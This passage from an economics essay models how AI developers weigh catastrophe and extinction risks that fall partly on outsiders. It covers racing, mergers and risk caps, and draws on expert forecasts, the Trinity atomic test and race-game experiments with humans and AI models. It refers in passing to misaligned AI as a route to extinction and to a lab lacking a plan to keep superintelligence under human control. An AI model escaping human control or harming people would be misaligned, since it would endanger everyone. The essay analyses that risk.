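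p/(1 − p) < (*a*/θ) × G/L.

The highest odds of disaster the developer would accept are therefore *a*/θ times the highest odds society would accept. The table converts those odds back into probabilities.

| *a*/θ | Developer's limit if society accepts 0.1% | If society accepts 1% | If society accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

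A developer that bears only a small share of the loss would accept exactly the risk that society would if its share of the gain were equally small, such as 2% of each. In the earlier example of a $3 trillion disaster in a distant region, a company with an even chance of having to pay would expect to bear a sixth of the loss. If it collected 2% of the gain, its factor would be 0.12, so it would be more cautious than society. If the chance of having to pay were only 1%, it would expect to bear a third of 1% of the loss. Its factor would then be 6, and it would accept a risk of 5.7% where society would accept 1%.

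Those figures treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Strictly, both shares are shares of welfare, because an extra billion dollars does less for a billionaire than for a million poor families. The formula also assumes that the developer decides only once whether to go ahead and knows the true probability of disaster.

Extinction would kill the director too, so the director's share of the loss cannot be zero. The factor is 1 for someone with as much to lose and to gain as the average person. A director with ten years left to live instead of forty has a quarter as much to lose. If that director also expected to gain two and a half times as much as the average person, the factor would be 2.5 ÷ 0.25, or 10.

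Money alone probably can't produce a factor of 10 or more, because extra wealth adds little to a rich founder's well-being. In Jones's model with γ at 2, doubling the average American's consumption would justify a 7.7% risk of extinction. For a founder who already consumed ten times the average, even unlimited consumption would justify only 1.4%, so the founder's factor is about a sixth.

A partial catastrophe removes these limits only if it spares the directors. A plague that kills at random would leave them in place. If the directors are spared, θ can approach zero, and the developer may accept an almost certain disaster.

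*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) is about when a single actor should deploy superintelligence. Waiting gives safety research time to make the AI less dangerous, but it leaves the actor exposed to other threats that superintelligence could end. In the simplest version, the actor should deploy once the probability of an AI disaster falls to the yearly risk from those other threats divided by the yearly rate at which research reduces the AI risk. If humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes and research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the actor should deploy when the AI risk is about 1%, or 10 times the yearly risk from other causes. A government that feared nuclear war, cared only about its own survival and put its yearly chance of destruction at 1% would deploy at about 9%.

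Such a government would use better safety techniques to deploy sooner. If the AI risk were 40% and a discovery halved it overnight, the government would deploy about seven years sooner, still at a 9% risk. Binder also describes a "risk compensation effect", in which publishing a safety technique increases existential risk. The technique might lead a selfish actor to deploy a system it would otherwise have withheld, at a risk acceptable to that actor but too high for humanity.

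### Paying for precautions

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a team left on its own chooses complete safety because precautions cost it nothing. Suppose instead that a safety level of s costs the team cs²/2, where c sets how expensive safety is. Each extra precaution then costs more than the one before. If success is worth 1 and the team's private loss is ℓ, its payoff is

1 − (1 − s)ℓ − cs²/2.

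If the team raises s by a tiny amount ε, it lowers its expected loss by εℓ and spends an extra εcs. It keeps adding precautions until the two amounts are equal, which happens at s = ℓ/c. If ℓ is larger than c, it chooses complete safety, s = 1.

If c = 0.5, complete safety would reduce a team's payoff by a quarter of the value of success. A team facing only extinction (ℓ = 1) would choose complete safety. A team facing only partial catastrophes, in which it loses a twentieth of the value of success (ℓ = 0.05), would choose s = 0.1 and cause a catastrophe nine times out of ten. The risk is that high because, in the original model, a project without precautions always ends in catastrophe.

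A real project could end in either kind of disaster. Suppose one disaster in ten would cause extinction and the rest would be partial catastrophes, with the same private losses as before. The average private loss is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. If a single precaution works equally well against both kinds, the team chooses s = 0.29.

The team might instead be able to buy protection against each kind of catastrophe separately. Suppose c is 0.05 for precautions against extinction and 0.45 for precautions against partial catastrophes, so that complete protection against both costs the same as before. Full protection against extinction costs the team 0.025 and removes an expected loss of 0.1, so the team buys full protection. It again stops at s = 0.1 for partial catastrophes.

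| Precautions | Probability of extinction | Probability of a partial catastrophe | Amount spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| One precaution against both | 7% | 64% | 0.021 |
| Separate precautions | 0% | 81% | 0.027 |

When one precaution covers both dangers, the team's fear for its own life gives outsiders some protection. The probability of a partial catastrophe is 64%, compared with 81% when the team can protect itself separately. But extinction is more likely than with separate precautions, because the team can't protect itself without also providing protection that it hardly values. Separate precautions solve that problem for the team but leave outsiders with almost no protection.

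Separate precautions would give the team a payoff of 0.93 instead of 0.88, so it has a reason to look for safety measures that protect only itself. This makes Tan's argument that survivable and existential disasters come from the same failure of alignment less reassuring. Even if most precautions today work against both kinds of disaster, a self-interested developer would fund research into precautions that work against only one.

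How well outsiders are protected depends on what share of disasters would be extinctions. If the share were 47% or more, a team with only a shared precaution would choose complete safety, and outsiders would be as safe as the team. If the share were 1%, the team would choose s = 0.12, leaving a 0.9% chance of extinction and an 87% chance of a partial catastrophe. The extinction risk would be lower than in the table only because a smaller share of disasters would be extinctions.

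Increasing the team's private loss from partial catastrophes would close the gap. With separate precautions, that loss would have to rise from 5% of the value of success to 50% before the team chose complete safety. With a shared precaution, 44% would be enough, because the threat of extinction would provide the rest of the incentive.

The risk of extinction falls to zero in these examples only because precautions are cheap compared with the danger. Suppose a careless project had a 10% chance of causing extinction, rather than a certainty, and c were still 0.5. Each precaution would then remove a tenth as much risk for the same money. The lone team would choose s = 0.2 and accept an 8% chance of killing everyone, including itself. A developer that thinks its technology is fairly safe may therefore do little to make it safer, even when its own directors would die in a disaster.

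### Deploying without a rival

In the earlier example of Tan's race, an AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 100. Racing players deploy the AGI once it is worth more than 12.5, while a player without a rival waits until it is worth 37.5.

Now suppose outsiders would lose 200 in the disaster and the players nothing. The total loss is the same, but a player without a rival would bear none of it, so its threshold is 10 divided by 0.8, or 12.5, the same as during the race.

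| Who would bear the loss of 200 | Two racing players | One player left alone | The two players merged | Planner who counts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two players, 100 each | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Outsiders | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

A player whose rival has dropped out still ignores what the rival would lose, but a merged project counts both players' losses. In this example, only the two players would suffer from a shared disaster, so the merged project would behave exactly as the planner would. A merger does not change the threshold when the victims are outsiders. If the merged project bore a tenth of the outside loss, its threshold would rise to 17.5.

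Even 12.5 may be too high for some partial catastrophes. In the model, an AGI that causes a disaster is worth nothing to whoever deployed it. That is certainly true of extinction, but a developer might still own a valuable system after customers used it to ruin a distant region. If the developer kept the AGI's full value either way, it would deploy at 10, as it would if there were no danger.

These thresholds show when deploying is better than never deploying, but a developer with no rival can also choose when to deploy. Tan includes a formula for how safety research reduces the danger over time but leaves the best deployment date to future work. For a sole developer, that date can be calculated from the formula. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 100% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, and the AGI costs 10, is worth 100 if it succeeds, and causes the developer a loss of D if it fails.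 If the developer discounts future gains at 5% a year, it maximizes its expected gain by deploying when the chance of disaster has fallen to 30/(100 + D).

| Who decides | Risk at deployment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing players | 90% | 1 year |
| Sole developer that loses only its product (D = 0) | 30% | 12 years |
| Sole developer that also loses 100 | 15% | 19 years |
| Sole developer that also loses 900 | 3% | 35 years |

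Ending the race helps outsiders a great deal, even if the developer cares nothing about them. It cuts the risk from 90% to 30% because the developer wants a product that works and no longer has to rush it out. The further reduction, from 30% to 3%, depends on how much the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe.

The second row holds only if the disaster destroys the product. A developer wants its system to follow instructions, so it would fix a fault that made the system useless to customers, but it has no such reason to stop the system from following a terrorist's instructions. If a disaster left its income untouched, the developer would gain nothing from waiting and would deploy at once.

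### The pace of a single lab

Gan's model is about how fast to develop AI, not when to deploy it. Labs slow down until V, the reduction in cumulative hazard from another month of delay, is too small to justify that delay. The monthly discount rate, r, is again 0.25%.

In the original model, every catastrophe destroys the developer's whole stake. Suppose that only a share θ of catastrophes do so and the rest leave the developer unharmed. A θ of 1 then means that the developer always loses everything it has, not that it counts what the world loses. If a sole developer takes an extra month, it lowers the hazard to its own stake by θV and receives its rewards a month later, which costs it r. It keeps slowing down until the two are equal, at

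V = r/θ.

A developer exposed to one catastrophe in ten therefore needs each month of delay to add ten times as much safety as a developer exposed to all of them does. Gan reports the risk at several values of V, for different numbers of labs, with and without a contest between them. Those risks also apply to a sole developer that stops at the same V.

| θ | Value of a month at which the developer stops slowing down | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe | Probability of one that ruins the developer |
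|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 69 months | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.33 | 0.75% | 55 months | 11.8% | 3.9% |
| 0.09 | 2.75% | about 37 months | 33% | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | about 28 months | 53% | 2.7% |
| 0.03 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% | 2.3% |

With no competitor, a single developer at θ = 0.05 runs the same risk as two labs racing each other at full exposure, and at θ = 0.03 it runs the same risk as three. The developer's own chance of ruin stays between 2% and 6% throughout the table, while the total risk rises from 5.8% to 75%. Judging only by its own chance of ruin, the developer would consider the project in the last row safer than the one in the first.

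If the catastrophes that ruin the developer are extinctions and the others are partial, the last column also gives the probability of extinction. At θ = 0.09, the developer would accept a 3% risk of extinction and a 30% risk of a partial catastrophe. This assumes that slowing down works equally well against both, much like the shared precaution in the previous model.

If AI is less dangerous, a sole developer can face a larger share of the danger itself (θ) and still go as fast as racing labs do in the main example. When full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, an extra month at that speed saves only 1.7% of hazard. A developer with a θ of about 0.14 would then go at full speed. One with a θ of 0.33 would accept a risk of about 10%, compared with 3.8% if it were exposed to every catastrophe. When the full-speed risk is 10%, a developer with a θ of 0.4 would go at full speed.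 When the risk is 5%, so would one with a θ of 0.8, because the danger would seem too small to wait for.

Impatience has the same effect as a small θ, because only the ratio r/θ matters. A developer that was exposed to every catastrophe but discounted the future at 9% a year instead of 3% would accept the 11.8% risk in the second row. Investors could lead it to accept that risk by demanding faster returns, even if it had no competitors.

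Many partial catastrophes would take a small part of the developer's stake every time, rather than occasionally taking all of it. If each one took a tenth, the developer would do best, among the research levels Gan allows, to put the maximum, 95% of its computing power, into capability research, at an 81% risk of catastrophe. Finishing in under 15 months instead of 69 would raise the value of its rewards by about 15%, while the extra danger would take away only about 8%. Frequent small losses deter the developer less than rare total ones because, however dangerous the project becomes, small losses can never take more than a tenth of its stake.

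### What merging rivals would change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives competition as one reason why companies may do too little about risk. Another is that the harm can fall on third parties, particularly when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A merger deals directly with competition, but the merged company's risks could still harm third parties.

In all the models above, a merger could greatly reduce the risk of extinction. If every catastrophe destroyed the labs' stakes, merging Gan's three racing labs would cut the risk from 75% to 5.8%. If only some catastrophes did, the three labs would race even harder, at the maximum research share, and run an 81% risk. A merger would then lower the risk to 11.8% at a θ of 0.33 but only to 75% at 0.03, because a single developer has less to fear from a catastrophe when θ is lower.

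A merger might even make partial catastrophes more likely where rivals had been restraining each other. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh, a lone firm slows down once the hazard is above 1. Suppose the hazard is 1.5. If every disaster ended the firm's profits, it would keep pace with safety research. If half the disasters spared its profits, it would act as if the hazard were 0.75 and race ahead. Two rivals facing the same hazard could still hold each other to a safe pace.

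Merged companies would also have more money and computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety towards speed, so combining firms shifts some of it back. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on how many firms are competing. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. This should work best against the model's "doom", which affects every firm whether or not it takes part. A well-funded monopolist would have less reason to spend on preventing disasters that affected only other people.

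Another benefit of a merger is the freedom to pause at the right moment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* divides development into the years before anyone can deploy AGI and a possible pause afterwards. Researchers may learn fastest just after the system exists, because they can then examine and test it. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months or a few years. The pause can be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests, or longer if it keeps failing them.

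A developer in a close race might lose its lead during such a pause, whereas a merged project could pause. But the merged project might test mainly for dangers to itself.

A merger also wouldn't change customers' incentives. In one of Katja Grace's examples for AI Impacts, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. The person believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about that, but uses the AI anyway because one more customer makes so little difference. A sole developer could more easily refuse to sell the service, because no competitor would sell it instead, but it would have to give up the revenue from all those customers.

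Since a merger doesn't change θ, a government might prefer to limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier company may run in a month, for example at 1%, as judged by outside assessors. Such a cap applies even to a developer that would bear little of the loss. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses the proposal and its difficulties.

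Merging companies would make the cap stricter, because it applies to each company separately. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would run a combined risk of 42%, compared with 16% for a single company. But the total risk under a monthly cap also depends on how long development takes. A sole developer that stayed at the limit for all 69 months of the slowest schedule above would run a 50% risk.

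A government could not safely promise both a cap on existential risk and a completion date for AI development unless it knew how productive safety research would be at worst. If the research went slowly, the developer would have to miss the date or break the cap. With productive enough research, a lab could meet both by first putting all its computing power into safety, then developing AI along the path it would have followed at full speed. This would be much easier for a developer that no rival could overtake in the meantime. Because the proposed cap covers only existential risk, a developer could obey it and still accept any level of risk of catastrophes that most people would survive.

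## What forecasts and past conduct show

Forecasters expect most AI catastrophes to fall short of extinction, so a cap on existential risk would miss most of them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about the risks of catastrophe and extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on political and economic questions, and the rest were experts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

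The AI experts' median forecasts were a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.1% and 0.38%. In both groups, the chance of extinction was at most a quarter of the chance of catastrophe. One argument for a lower extinction forecast was that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

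These forecasts are dated, since the participants last revised them in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Answers to such questions also depend heavily on wording. When the institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median estimate for a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity was 1% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The estimate for the smaller event was about 12 times the higher of these two.

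Forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. These events resemble the disaster in the distant region, where the developer had nothing to lose. Forecasters also considered democracies becoming authoritarian, a harm from which a developer might gain. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

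Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

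Those percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the risks overlap a great deal. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. The thresholds are also very unequal. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold.

In an older survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a category that includes outcomes people survive. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Directors would fear disempowerment as well as extinction if an AI took control from everyone, but they might not mind disempowerment if they were the ones taking control. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much of the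 danger would restrain them.

| Who answered | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies because of AI | 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Experts on all AI risks, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophic outcome | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
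| AI experts, 2026 | An AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| AI experts, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies because of AI, after rapid progress | 2050 | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | 10% |

Neither of the two newest surveys gives a separate figure for extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate from the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users in February 2025 put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average, with AI accounting for about eight of those nine percentage points. That is more than double the tournament experts' figure. It may still be too low, because users earn points for accuracy, and those who wrongly predicted survival would not be alive to lose any.

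MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts Saeri and colleagues consulted considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the 24 risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Peter Slattery, who helped lead the study, told MIT Sloan that those best placed to reduce the risks are not the most likely to suffer from them. This supports the idea that developers bear a small share of the losses from partial catastrophes. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because most of the 24 risks, such as fraud and discrimination, could not kill everyone.

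### When one precaution serves both

A developer that feared only its own death would also protect outsiders if the same precautions prevented both extinction and partial catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues' categories suggest that some precautions would. They define "dangerous capabilities" as abilities, such as weapons design and hacking, that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure. A separate category covers people who deliberately use AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave the two categories almost the same chance of a catastrophic outcome, 21.5% and 21.0%, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helped make a bioweapon could belong in either.

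Withholding the ability to design a pathogen from AI models would protect people from both terrorists and a misaligned AI, while other precautions, such as screening customers, work against only one of them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misalignment, misuse, careless organisations and competition need not share causes or require the same safeguards. Misuse, for example, may begin with a system that works as its makers intended.

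They also trace the steps from an initial failure to extinction. The harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and then survival and recovery have to fail too. Precautions against the early steps help everyone, while those against the last steps, such as sealed shelters with years of food, might save a few thousand people from a plague that killed everybody else. A developer that built such shelters for its staff would turn an extinction into a partial catastrophe from its own point of view, without saving anyone else.

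Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this could happen but attach no probabilities to it. The experts in the Delphi study estimated the effect of practical, affordable precautions in general, which they thought would cut the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 to five. Those five include dangerous capabilities, weapons, unemployment and the concentration of power. A developer's directors could expect to survive the last two comfortably.

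Even if precautions against extinction and partial catastrophes overlap, the forecasts suggest that fear of extinction would only partly protect outsiders. The tournament's figures imply that 18 to 25% of the largest AI catastrophes would be extinctions, well below the 47% at which a lone developer with a shared precaution chose complete safety in the earlier calculation. Including smaller disasters would lower the share further.

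### The atmosphere and the fallout

When the United States tested the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, it was close to being a sole developer. Germany had surrendered in May, American investigators had already found that German scientists were far from building a bomb, and the Soviet Union would not test one until 1949. The test raised fears of both extinction and a partial catastrophe. Physicists had asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and doctors feared that radioactive dust would fall on nearby ranches and towns.

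The physicist Edward Teller raised the first danger in the summer of 1942, at a meeting led by Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalls deciding that nobody must build the bomb unless calculations firmly ruled the danger out, because it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Americans then feared that Germany was ahead, so if Compton remembered correctly, the risk of extinction could outweigh the pressure to win even a desperate race.

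The best-known written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. It concludes that heated air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so a chain reaction was unlikely to spread. It also recommends further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor.

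Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that a risk above about three in a million would have stopped the project. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, denied that anyone had calculated such odds and maintained that ignition was impossible. Even Compton's limit would have given less than full weight to every life, since a three in a million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

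The Manhattan Project took fallout seriously only in the last months before the Trinity test. Joseph Hirschfelder, one of the scientists who predicted it, recalled that few colleagues believed the prediction, though they didn't dare ignore it. When a Los Alamos doctor brought a safety plan to General Leslie Groves, the project's director, Groves accused him of being a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers, according to *Atomic Doctors* (2020), by the doctor's grandson, James L. Nolan Jr.

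Groves sent out radiation monitors and kept soldiers ready to evacuate nearby towns, but nobody warned the residents. Afterwards the Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded. Observers in a shelter north of the bomb left soon after the blast because an instrument there showed radiation rising. Ranching families under the cloud stayed at home, where many drank rainwater collected from their roofs.

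Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. Warren recommended holding any similar test at least 150 miles from where people lived. A review completed in 2010 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that radiation in some public areas had reached about 10,000 times the level now allowed. In 2020 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

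Louis Hempelmann, who ran the health group at Los Alamos, later said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but that neither they nor the project could prove it. He added, "So we just assumed we got away with it." Congress began compensating people downwind of the Nevada test site in 1990 but left out those downwind of Trinity until July 2025. The government that ran the Trinity test therefore bore almost none of these losses for 80 years, and by then few of the people who had lived downwind in 1945 were still alive.

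Trinity is limited evidence that a developer guards against its own death and neglects its neighbours, because the two dangers also differed in other ways. The project could investigate ignition of the atmosphere by giving a few physicists time to calculate. To protect the neighbours, it would have had to move or delay the test, or reveal that something dangerous was about to happen. By July 1945 the leading physicists also thought ignition was practically impossible, so going ahead did not worry them. If they had put the chance at one in a thousand, their decision would be much stronger evidence of how they valued their own lives.

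The neglect was partly due to haste. Groves wanted a result before President Truman met Stalin at the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after the test. He overrode the project's meteorologist, who preferred dates later that week. The war against Japan was still killing thousands of people every day, and a planner who considered the harm to everyone might have accepted several hundred cancers to end the war sooner.

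Secrecy explains why nobody warned the ranchers beforehand, but it's a weaker explanation for the silence afterwards. The bomb was public knowledge once it had destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, and it would have been easy to tell families to stop drinking from their cisterns. The government did buy 75 cattle with radiation burns from local ranchers to study them. It seems more likely that the government left the families uninformed because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity. If so, the prospect of liability encouraged concealment.

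A year later the United States tested two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The war was over and no other country had a bomb, so neither combat nor a close rival explains its conduct. This time it moved the atoll's 167 inhabitants away first. They went hungry on the atoll where the Navy put them, and their community has never been able to return for good. Under less pressure, the sole developer took more care not to irradiate people living near its tests, but still let much of the harm from the tests fall on them.

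### Paying people to race

Trinity was a single event with several explanations that are hard to separate. An experiment can change only the danger to the person taking the risk and hold everything else fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 340 people complete a race in pairs, with each person running an imaginary technology company.

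In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had always played Unsafe, and half that if the winner had played it half the time. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

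Higher private risk made players only slightly more cautious. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and found no meaningful difference.

The drop from 64% to 56% is less reliable. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and about 70% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found that the difference was no longer statistically significant. One caption reverses the direction of the effect, but the table of averages and the regressions both show that the 10% group was the least safe.

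The payoffs help to explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. That risk applied only to players who chose Unsafe in every round. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length, and the other player always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright and earns 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of 99.4.

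Players responded more to each other. The odds that someone chose Unsafe were about twice as high if their rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that people took more risk when they fell behind, but the evidence is weaker. This effect applied when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in others. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

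Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, the models played Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% for humans. These choices may not reflect any weighing of risk. An eighth, smaller model, tested in detail, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

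Every player in both studies had a rival. Pham and colleagues give a payoff rule for larger groups, and if it is extended to one player, a Safe round earns 3 points and an Unsafe round earns 4. A lone player who always chose Safe would finish nine rounds with 127 points. One who always chose Unsafe would finish with 136, but even a 10% risk of losing them all reduces the average to 122.4. A lone player should therefore play Safe at every risk level in the experiment.

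That changes if most setbacks hurt somebody else. If nine in ten fell on outsiders and left the lone player's earnings untouched, the player's own risk from always choosing Unsafe would be 1%, 6% or 9% in the three groups. At 1% or 6%, the player would earn more by choosing Unsafe in every round. The player would choose Safe only at 9%, where the project would almost certainly end in a disaster for someone.

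### What AI companies do while they compete

The heads of leading AI companies say that their own products might cause a catastrophe, but they continue to build them. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability at about 10 to 25% in interviews, and that none of the three had slowed down by early 2025.

Some of these estimates include outcomes short of extinction. Amodei's was for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which many people, including Amodei, could survive. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, was clearer in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to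 the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

Amodei called for a slowdown that month to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Demis Hassabis supported the call, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The companies were asking for one that would also bind their rivals, which a developer would want whether it feared extinction or only being overtaken.

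In the same month, six companies committed to less in a voluntary accord on safety audits with the White House. An audit can reveal that an AI model is dangerous, but it doesn't remove the reward for finishing first. In Gan's model, stricter safety requirements achieve little unless a common rule also controls speed.

A misaligned AI is the danger most likely to kill a developer's own directors, so by the argument from self-interest, they should guard against it first. If Hubinger is right, one of the companies most outspoken about that danger was building increasingly capable models without a plan for controlling the most powerful ones. But Hubinger's statement may not reflect what the directors believe. Axios reports that many people took it for a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear.

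Companies have shown some restraint over dangers that fall mostly on other people. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants saw this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to restrict. Others thought such voluntary restraint made government action less likely, which would give a company a reason to hold back. The United States still intervened soon afterward, suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026.

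We can't infer from this what the same companies would do without rivals. Suppose an executive believes that a new system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and builds it. If nobody else could build one, we could infer that the executive's private loss was below 9, meaning that death seemed less than nine times as bad as success seemed good. Now suppose the executive also thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will otherwise build an equally dangerous system, and that coming second is worth nothing. Building then makes sense for any private loss up to 90. If the rival is 99% certain to build, the limit is 900. So when a rival is very likely to build, we can infer little from an executive's decision to build about how much they fear extinction.

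Restraint is just as hard to interpret. A company that withholds a dangerous model while its rivals press on might be even more careful alone, when it would lose less by waiting. Or it might be withholding the model to win the trust of customers and governments who could otherwise choose a rival. A sole developer's customers would have no alternative, so it would no longer have that reason for caution.
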